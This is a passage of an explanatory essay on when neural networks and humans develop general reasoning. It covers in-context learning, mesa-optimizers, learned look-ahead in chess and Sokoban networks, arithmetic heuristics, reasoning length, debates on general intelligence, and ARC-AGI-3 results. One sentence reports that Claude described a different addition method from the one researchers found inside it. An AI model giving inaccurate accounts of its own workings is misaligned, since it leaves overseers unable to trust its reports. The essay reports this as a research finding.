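Some of the networks changed methods during training, and the direction of the change depended on the task. With fixed character labels, they first used the prompt and gradually came to rely on their weights. Ku and colleagues compare this shift to genetic assimilation. With waves at α = 0.8, networks first relied on their weights and later came to use the prompt, especially if the points had little noise.

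Ku and colleagues propose that a network first adopts whichever method is easier to learn, even if the other is better in the end. To measure how hard each method was to learn, they added up the loss over training in an environment where only that method worked. A method that is easy to learn brings the loss down early and so has a small total. The total was smaller for using the prompt in the character task and for using the weights in the wave task. These results make sense, because matching two characters is easier than memorising 1,623 labels, and storing one average wave is easier than fitting a wave to ten points.

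They then made memorising easier by cutting the number of characters from 1,623 to 100. Seeing every character at least once takes about 13,000 random draws from the full set but only about 520 from the smaller one. The networks now relied first on information stored in their weights and later on information in the prompt, the reverse of what happened with fixed labels and the full set.

This is good evidence that ease of learning determines which strategy a network uses first. It doesn't explain the later switch, because with 100 characters and labels that rarely changed, an up-to-date memory would have been more accurate than the prompt. The switch may have happened because the training method, as is standard, made smaller and smaller changes to the weights over time. At the label stability used here, about a third of labels differ after 1,000 steps, and weights that change slowly may not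 keep up.

All these networks are far simpler than a language model, and the differences could affect the results. A small network is trained on the same characters or rules thousands of times, whereas a language model is trained on most passages of text only a few times and so has less opportunity to memorise them. Text also mixes common and rare items, and Chan and colleagues found both kinds of learning in one network when its training data had that mix. Singh and colleagues made their task more like language by replacing the characters with the numerical codes that a language model uses for words, and in-context learning still faded. But the task was still to match items with arbitrary labels, so the result doesn't show that a language model would lose in-context learning with longer training.

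### When training should produce search

Deliberation involves a search among possible actions, so it requires more than copying a label. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a network that does this search itself. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer and contrasted it with one that relies on heuristics tuned during training.

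| Condition | Reason | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Many different situations | Training cannot prepare a response to each one | More search |
| A long list of responses that one short procedure could replace | The procedure takes up less space | More search |
| A large and flexible network | It can represent more procedures, including search | More search |
| A bias towards simple solutions | It favours the short procedure | More search |
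| Storage for intermediate results | Search takes many steps | More search |
| A penalty on running time | A prepared response is faster | Less search |
| Search that programmers have built in | The network has less need of its own | Less search |

They also expected a network to be more likely to learn search if it has to predict people, who themselves search for good actions. But they noted that training works by small improvements, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of its parts are in place.

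A simple model shows why variety should matter. Training has a total of P units of "optimization power" to spend, where each unit halves the range of behaviours still under consideration. It can use some of this to build a search procedure that contributes x units in any situation, which takes f(x) units. It divides the rest among N situations that all need different behaviour. Each situation then gets

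(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose, with invented values, that P is 1,000 and f(x) is x².

| Situations N | Best amount of search x | Units per situation without search | Units per situation with the best amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500 | 500.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 55 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 10 | 31.6 |

Search is hardly worth building for two situations, but with 100, all the training should go into it. The calculation is similar to the one for 60 kinds of crisis that are each too rare to produce an instinct. It assumes that nothing learned for one situation helps in another. If a few dozen heuristics can each help in many situations, training can produce a network that handles the variety without search.

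The experiments with small networks support part of the list, though they concern general procedures of any kind. Variety and a bias towards simple solutions (a penalty on large weights) both favoured the general method. Greater size made the general method less likely in Raventós and colleagues' networks. A large network can represent more procedures, as Hubinger and colleagues expected, but it can also store more answers.

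Games provide more direct evidence. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess program. In positions with a single best line of play, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 percent accuracy. The network also depended on this information, since activity on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on its current move.

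Leela's network learned to look ahead even though Leela normally adds a search written by its programmers. On Hubinger and colleagues' list, that search should have made learned look-ahead less necessary. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the evidence of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh future moves. It also found that the network handles different kinds of captures and checkmates in different ways, which looks more like several specialised searches than one general one.

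*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. The network was trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which Daw and colleagues used to represent habit. Yet researchers could read a plan for the whole board from its internal activity, and the way the plan formed suggested a search. So training that only reinforces successful actions can produce a network that plans. The network could also store information from one step to the next, which was one of the conditions on the list.

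Language models also look ahead, at least over a line or two. According to The Decoder, researchers at Anthropic found that its model Claude picks rhyming words before writing the lines that lead up to them, and that changing those words changes the poem.

None of this shows that a network can search for a good action in every kind of problem. Hubinger and colleagues expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also predicted that it would appear in tasks with many branching possibilities, and that prediction has held up well.

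### Arithmetic from many small rules

Addition seems ideal for a general procedure, because the method children learn at school works for numbers of any length. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a method in four language models but found a "bag of heuristics".

The main example is 226 − 68. One unit in the network, called a neuron, becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the answers in that range a little more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number or an answer with a certain remainder. No single neuron determines the answer, but several can do so together. For example, 158 is the only number between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so three neurons that each made answers with one of these properties more likely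 could together pick it out.

In the model that Nikankin and colleagues studied most closely, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers (1.5 percent of the total) were enough to produce most of the correct answers to arithmetic problems. The researchers could match 91 percent of these neurons to a rule that a person would recognise. When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. In a model whose earlier versions were public, the rules built up gradually, and the researchers found no sign that it had first used a different method.

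The models may have had little chance to learn the school method, which works digit by digit, because they handled every number up to several hundred as a single symbol. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read separate digits might do arithmetic differently.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes that models do have a procedure for addition. In three models of similar size, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, the researchers found that the internal code for a number combines a position along a line with positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A model can then add by rotation. To add 7 and 8, for example, it can turn seven places and then eight on the circle of ten, ending at 5, the last digit of 15. The line and the circle of 100 supply the rest of the answer. When the researchers replaced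 a model's code for a number with the one their formula predicted, the model's answers were nearly as good as before.

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to all numbers ending in 8 can implement a rule about last digits and also be part of a circular representation of the ten digits. Anthropic's researchers similarly found that Claude adds along two paths at once, one approximate and one exact. Researchers still dispute whether these components are organised enough to count as one procedure. Either way, a model can solve almost any short sum without using the method people learn.

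A general procedure for addition should also work however someone writes the problem. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same problems in digits and in words. The median accuracy was 87.4 percent for digits, 36.4 percent for English words, 17.9 percent for Spanish and 6.8 percent for Italian. A model was more likely to solve a problem in words if it used the same neurons it used for digits, and it almost always failed otherwise.

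Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, reach a more favourable conclusion. In three models, they found a small set of neurons that contributed to arithmetic whether the problem was written in symbols, as computer code or as a short story. When a model solved a problem in one form but not another, they copied the activity of these neurons from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction. But they copied the activity from layers where the answer is already present, so the transfer may have supplied the answer instead of repairing the calculation.

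The two studies also set different tasks. Naganna and colleagues identified the neurons from problems the models had solved, and the answers were always in digits, whereas de Varda and colleagues' models had to deal with number words. Models may therefore use the same last stage of calculation for problems written in different forms, but often fail to translate a problem into the form that this stage needs. Larger models may be better at this translation. Anthropic reports that larger models share more of their internal machinery between languages, although its evidence comes from finding opposites of words, not from arithmetic.

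### How long a model reasons

In all these arithmetic experiments, the models had to answer at once. Reasoning models, which developers have sold since late 2024, write out intermediate steps first. A network does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, so it can do more calculation by writing more. It can also look back at the intermediate results it has written down, and Hubinger and colleagues thought this kind of storage would favour search.

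At each step, a reasoning model calculates how likely every possible next piece of text is, including a marker that ends the reasoning. Training determines when that marker becomes likely, and the model usually has no separate part that works out whether more thought is worthwhile. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its model R1 describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that was rewarded only for correct answers and for keeping to a format. During training, its reasoning grew much longer and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

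Keramati and colleagues' planning-time rule suggests why a reward like this could lead to too much reasoning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a second check takes 1,000 more words and raises the chance of a correct answer from 99 to 99.1 percent. If length carries no penalty, the check is worth making. If every 1,000 words carries a penalty of 1 percentage point, the check is no longer worth making. It would still be worth making on a hard problem where it raised the chance from 40 to 55 percent. Some developers penalise length in training. Many also let users choose a level of effort or set a limit. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, came with a router that sent easy questions to a faster model.

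Xingyu Chen and colleagues showed in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) that models can reason more than they need to. One model worked through 13 solutions before it gave the sum of 2 and 3. On mathematics problems, the first solution was usually correct and the later ones added little.

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Yue Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a different fault on hard problems, where models often dropped a promising approach after a few lines and tried another. Their wrong answers could therefore be longer than their right ones without developing any one idea far enough. Making it harder for a model to switch approaches improved its accuracy without further training.

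*The Illusion of Thinking* (Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty, such as the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 1,023 moves with ten discs. On easy puzzles, models that did not write out their reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but near the point where they began to fail completely they wrote less, although they had plenty of room left. Critics replied that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible and that a full list of moves could be too long for a model to print. Under the planning-time rule, stopping early could also be sensible if further reasoning had almost no chance of success.

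These three studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and later models may well divide their effort better. The length of a model's text is also an imperfect measure of how much it has reasoned. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described a different method from the one they had found inside it.

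## What the human case implies for artificial systems

Researchers can rarely tell from a large model's weights whether it has a general procedure, so many people try to predict how artificial intelligence will develop from how humans became general reasoners. Some think human ancestors crossed a threshold that machines will also cross, perhaps suddenly, while others think humans accumulated many separate skills and that machines are doing the same.

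### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

Thane Ruthenis defends the threshold in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), an essay on making powerful AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He compares general intelligence with Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program if it has enough time and memory. A computer either has it or lacks it. He argues that humans can likewise form a concept of anything with a regular structure, from an atom to a stock market, and then plan with it. In his example, someone forgets everything about tic-tac-toe, hears the rules again and has an hour to think. She will see that the centre square is valuable before imagining a single game. Ruthenis thinks a mind without general intelligence could find this out only by trial and error.

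Ruthenis allows that general intelligence might be weak at first. A system could have it but give it little computing power and rely on heuristics in most cases, as people do. Developers might then fail to notice it and test their safety methods on a system that still ran mostly on heuristics. Ruthenis expects those methods to fail once reasoning took over.

A general ability could plausibly go unnoticed in this way. In Bear and Rand's model, deliberation rarely changes what an agent does, so a record of ordinary behaviour would hardly reveal it. But developers can deliberately put a system in an unfamiliar situation, like the dried-up river that made the forager's reasoning obvious. They would miss a weak general ability only if it were too weak to help there or if, as Ruthenis thinks, they couldn't tell which situations were really unfamiliar.

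One commenter on the essay replied that some extremely simple machines are Turing-complete, and that computers differ in usefulness mostly because of their memory and programs. The commenter thinks minds are similar, in that other animals also plan and form abstractions, but only humans have the language and culture to accumulate the results. Ruthenis answered that an animal couldn't use a culture even if it had one, because a new concept is useless to a mind that can't plan with it.

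The commenter also asked what the world would look like if there were no threshold. Ruthenis said that some animals would then succeed by strategies people could never understand, and that people would be unable to comprehend much of the universe. The commenter pointed out that people could not comprehend most of it until they had spent centuries pooling observations and building instruments. People's understanding today is therefore consistent with both views.

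The Polar Inuit support the commenter's view, since their general intelligence did not enable them to reinvent the kayak once the tradition was lost. But culture alone doesn't explain why humans began to accumulate knowledge while chimpanzees, which also copy, did not. Another commenter suggested, much as Pinker does, that human hands made intelligence more useful. If ravens really do picture pulling up the string before they try it, they have a little of the ability that Ruthenis thinks a mind either has or lacks, which would be evidence against a strict threshold.

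Human history could also have changed suddenly without any new component in the brain. Suppose each useful idea leads on average to *r* further ideas. One idea then eventually produces 1/(1 − *r*) ideas, counting itself. The total is 2 if *r* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99, and it has no limit if *r* reaches 1. A slightly better memory or slightly more patient teachers could raise *r* enough to start runaway growth. General methods also took over quite abruptly in some of the small networks, though each method worked on only one kind of task.

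Ruthenis names Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares among those who share his pessimism about alignment, without claiming to speak for them. They disagree with him about generality, which they say in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* comes in degrees. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue could play only chess, whereas the algorithms behind AlphaGo, which mastered Go, could also learn chess and Atari games. Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody has a mature theory of generality, and suggest judging a mind by how much it can learn instead of how much it knows.

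### Are people barely general?

Anna Salamon proposed in 2010 that humans are on the cusp of general intelligence. Brains evolve slowly and civilisation grew fast, so the first species able to build a civilisation would probably have had barely enough intelligence to do it. This inference assumes that a lack of intelligence was what had prevented civilisation until then. But people had brains of modern size for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. If the delay was due to climate, small populations or too little accumulated knowledge, people may have been intelligent enough long before they built a civilisation.

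Salamon describes people who train for years to earn more money without first spending a few hours comparing salaries. Most habits make sense under the planning-time rule, but this one doesn't. To use invented numbers, if five hours of research raised lifetime earnings of $2 million by an expected 1 percent, each hour would be worth $4,000. Most of these people could compare salaries if somebody asked them to. They may lack the ability to recognise when thinking is worthwhile, which Pennycook and Rand treat as a separate part of intelligence.

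Sarah Constantin, in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), reached a similar view after reading text by GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The text seemed normal when she skimmed it, but when she concentrated, she noticed that a unicorn named for its single horn had four horns a sentence later, and that the morning mist cleared as day turned to dusk. A few of her acquaintances found nothing wrong even when she asked them to look for flaws.

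Constantin's examples show that fluent writing is weak evidence of reasoning, in a person or a machine. Her title, "Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences," is a stronger claim than the examples support. A woman who skims an article about video games still has the ability to reason about it, just as she still has the ability to swim when she is on land. Constantin also concluded that explicit reasoning was generally beyond machine learning, which was true of the systems of 2019 but no longer holds.

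### General compared with what?

Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, argued in late 2025 that it is wrong to call human intelligence general. People are good at moving through the physical world and dealing with one another, but computers easily beat them at chess. He said people think their intelligence is general because they can't imagine the problems they can't solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis said that any finite mind has to specialise to some degree, but that the brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data.

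LeCun answered by comparing the number of possible rules with the number a brain could embody. With *n* yes-or-no inputs there are 2ⁿ possible situations, and so 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules for giving each situation a yes or a no. He estimated that describing all the connections in a brain would take about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so a brain can embody at most 2 to that power different rules. With 52 inputs there are already more possible rules than that, and the optic nerve has about a million fibres.

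The count is right, but nearly all of those rules are lists of answers with no pattern, and no animal would benefit from knowing them. The rules that matter in life have regularities, such as similar things behaving alike, and Koenigshofer thinks these regularities are why general intelligence could evolve. Human intelligence can therefore handle only a tiny part of what is logically possible and still cover a very wide range of the problems that have a solution worth finding.

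The economist Robin Hanson proposes an explanation of that range without a special reasoning component. Bacteria make many more enzymes than they need in any one place, and the surplus makes it easier for new uses to arise through random mutation. Hanson suggests that brains likewise contain a very large set of mental tools that can combine in many ways. Once human ancestors had enough tools to copy one another reliably, good combinations could emerge far faster through culture than through genetic evolution. If he is right, AI should improve fairly steadily as engineers collect more tools, with an occasional jump when they find an important one.

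His account fits the finding that large models do arithmetic with many small rules, but it has trouble explaining why humans would keep spare brain tissue that takes energy to maintain. Selection can't preserve that tissue just because it will help descendants adapt. The extra tools must already have been useful to the people who had them, for example by helping them learn or recover from an injury.

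### Can a machine become general by imitation?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen or what works. He thinks animals, including human babies, learn mainly by acting and seeing the results, and only a little by imitation. Patel objected that people couldn't survive in the Arctic if they each had to work out for themselves how to hunt seals.

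The evidence on human copying supports Patel on how much people imitate and Sutton on what imitation needs. Critical learners do well because they can check whether a copied behaviour works, and even the copiers who won Rendell's tournament needed someone else to have tried things. A model that only predicts text can't check its answers against the world. But developers now also reward models for solving problems, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, and a model that starts from human text doesn't have to begin with blind trial and error. People learn in roughly the same order, copying first and then learning from results.

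### What our own existence can't tell us

Some people argue that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to build something comparable before long. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom warned in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that this argument ignores a selection effect. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did. Even if it evolved on only one suitable planet in a billion, everyone who asked would find that it had evolved on theirs.

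Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question in probability. Suppose intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in ten if it is easy and one in a billion if it is hard, and the universe is large enough to contain observers either way. On one view, our existence is then no evidence for either possibility. On another, the self-indication assumption, we should favour a theory in proportion to how many observers it predicts, so our existence would favour "easy" by 100 million to one. Many philosophers find this rule hard to accept because it favours any theory that predicts more observers.

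Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that depends less on our own existence. Flexible behaviour evolved separately in birds and octopuses, and humans could have existed without either. This suggests that evolution can reach that level without extraordinary luck. It can't show that getting from there to human reasoning was easy, because no other animal has done it.

Timing gives some evidence about that distance. Suppose, for illustration, that evolution needed five very unlikely steps within five billion years. On the rare planets where all five happened in time, they would fall at random over the whole period, and the gap between one step and the next would be shorter than six million years only about 0.6 percent of the time. Human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six or seven million years ago, so whatever has happened since seems too quick to be one of these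 steps. But the result depends on the starting point. If the step to a reasoner is counted from when brains appeared, say 500 million years ago, the chance of a gap that short rises to 41 percent.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a probabilistic version of the evolutionary argument still holds after these corrections. It gives some reason to think general intelligence isn't astronomically hard to produce, but little evidence about which method would produce it.

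### Language models in unfamiliar games

Ruthenis also wrote in 2023 that language models had "a wealth of crystallized intelligence, but zero fluid intelligence", a claim that researchers can test more directly. Crystallized intelligence is stored knowledge and skill, while fluid intelligence is the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. He argued that a model could add 3 to a variable with the made-up name "vulpnftj" only because training had given it a procedure with an empty slot for a name, and that it could not build a new procedure.

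ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this with simple video games that have no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games. When the test launched in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent for OpenAI's newest model on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

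A different harness, the Provider Adapter, raised Astra's score to 99.9 percent. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had already reported how much such settings helped an earlier model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent. Still, using the adapter isn't obviously unfair when comparing Astra with people, since human players also remember their earlier reasoning.

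GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with the adapter by December, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Hamza Faisal, 2026). In a separate competition for systems that anyone can run offline, the winning team scored 72.56 percent.

The scoring makes progress look more sudden than it may have been. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level is

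(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. A system that finished every level with twice as many actions as the human baseline would score only 25 percent. One that needed 26 percent more actions would score about 63. Solving a level also takes many correct inferences in a row. If a level needs 20, a system that gets each one right 80 percent of the time solves about 1 percent of levels, while one that gets 98 percent right solves 67 percent. A jump from 0.5 to 62.7 percent is therefore possible without crossing any threshold in how the system works.

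Astra's play is nonetheless hard to reconcile with having no fluid intelligence. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, so it wasn't just trying things until something worked. It invented a compact notation for recording its plans and each game's rules. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, then added one for combat and one to predict how patrols would move. These look a lot like the new procedures that Ruthenis said a language model couldn't build.

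He anticipated this kind of result, writing that a new game might be so similar to familiar ones that a model could solve it by blending strategies it already had. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how closely Astra's training resembled these games, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had warned that the reasoning of earlier models depended on how well their training covered a subject. But if success in any new game could come from blending old strategies, the claim no longer predicts what models will fail to do.

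We can't tell from the scores whether Astra has one general procedure or thousands of narrow ones that combine well. To find out, researchers would have to examine the network, as they did with the chess and arithmetic models. Success in these games also doesn't establish competence elsewhere. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. Astra's success doesn't prove Ruthenis wrong about the models of 2023 either, because developers had not yet trained those models to reason at length before acting.

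### Paying for a brain and paying for a model

A brain uses a lot of energy even at rest, and thinking hard adds little. Every child has to grow a new brain, and parents can't copy their knowledge into it. A developer can train a model once and run any number of copies, but every answer takes additional computing.

Suppose that reasoning is worth *b* whenever someone needs it, and that a person needs it with probability *f*. If everyone has to carry the ability at a cost of *c*, it is worthwhile when

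*f* × *b* > *c*,

however many people there are. If one training run costs *T* and serves *n* people, and each use costs *r*, it is worthwhile when

*n* × *f* × (*b* − *r*) > *T*.

With invented values of $100 for *b*, $10 for *c*, $1 for *r* and $10 million for *T*, the difference is large.

| Who has the ability | How often a person must need it |
|---|---|
| Each person, in her own brain | 10% |
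| A model that serves 1 million people | 10% |
| A model that serves 100 million people | 0.1% |
| A model that serves 1 billion people | 0.01% |

Wallace's puzzle therefore hardly arises for a popular model. Its developer can afford to include an ability that only one user in 10,000 ever needs, and can prepare the model for problems that nobody has yet faced, which natural selection cannot do. However, a larger model usually takes more computing for every answer, including the easy ones, so part of the burden of having the ability recurs with each use.

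### Should machines think more than people do?

Under the planning-time rule, a machine should reason when the expected improvement is worth more than the price of the computing plus any loss from delay, so cheaper computing should lead to more reasoning. Machines can also avoid one of the main drawbacks of human deliberation, which is that it takes attention away from other things. A forager who is planning her route can't follow her sister's story at the same time, but a developer can run a second copy of a model to handle the other task.

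Computing isn't always cheap, however. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted. Astra's best run on the standard harness cost $26,098, enough to pay for about 2,000 human attempts. The energy a player's brain used per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. These prices measure different things, since the model's price has to cover more than energy and the players' fee paid for their time, but they show that a problem people solve easily can be expensive for a machine to work through.

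Given that a machine has to play, though, more thought can save money.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Score on the standard harness | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

The maximum reasoning setting scored highest and cost the least, probably because a model that understands a game sooner wastes fewer moves. The low setting scored worse than no reasoning, so scores didn't rise steadily with more reasoning. With the adapter, every setting scored at least 96.7 percent, and extra reasoning made little difference to the score.

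Storing answers is also more worthwhile for machines than for people. Suppose reasoning through a problem costs 1 cent and training the answer into the model costs $1,000. Storing the answer saves money after 100,000 repetitions. No forager will face the same problem that often, but a model with 100 million users may do so in a day. A machine should therefore store answers to far more problems than a person does, and reason through the rare ones. Whether it reasons more than people overall depends on what people ask it. Even when reasoning is cheap, errors still build up over a long chain of it, and a simple rule can still predict better when there is little data.

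### Learning from machines that learned from people

People who ask an AI system for an answer are copying, and much of the system's knowledge comes from people. Katherine Collins and colleagues apply Rogers's paradox to this loop in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*. They simulate 1,000 agents in a world where the best behaviour has a 1 percent chance of changing at each step. Agents that know the best behaviour have a 93 percent chance of surviving each step, and the others have an 85 percent chance. An agent can try to find the behaviour on its own, which works about 63 percent of the time after a penalty is applied, or it can copy another agent or an AI without a penalty. After each step, the AI updates to match the average knowledge of the population.

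As in Rogers's original model, letting agents copy freely doesn't leave the population better off in the long run, even when they can copy an AI. Making the AI easier to learn from relative to human teachers doesn't change this. Blocking access whenever the AI is likely to be worse than individual learning doesn't change it either, though agents then rely on the AI much less.

What does help is critical learning, in which agents fall back on individual learning if the AI's answer is wrong. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, for example, a critical learner succeeds with probability

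1 − (0.20 × 0.37) = 93 percent.

The population also does better if the AI can easily and reliably learn about the world on its own. If the AI often reaches wrong conclusions, the population does worse unless people check them. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) follows up with a simulation of three AI systems instead of one, which avoids the paradox by matching each learner to a suitable source.

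Both checking and falling back on one's own reasoning may get harder with disuse. In another version of Collins and colleagues' simulation, each use of the AI reduces an agent's chance of finding the answer on its own by a tenth. After ten uses in a row, that chance falls from 63 to 22 percent, and the critical learner's 93 percent falls to 84. The AI then learns from a less knowledgeable population, so its answers get worse too. When agents could also learn from other people, which carried a higher penalty but didn't reduce their skill, they gradually went back to doing so, and the population kept its knowledge.

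The rate of skill loss is assumed rather than measured. The simulated AI also has only the knowledge of the average agent, whereas a real one can combine the knowledge of many specialists. A person who asks it about an unfamiliar root may get a better answer than any of her neighbours could give. As in the other models of critical learning, the most important assumption is that people can tell when an answer is wrong. If the AI gives them a recipe that contains a slow poison and they don't notice, it may later learn the same recipe from them.
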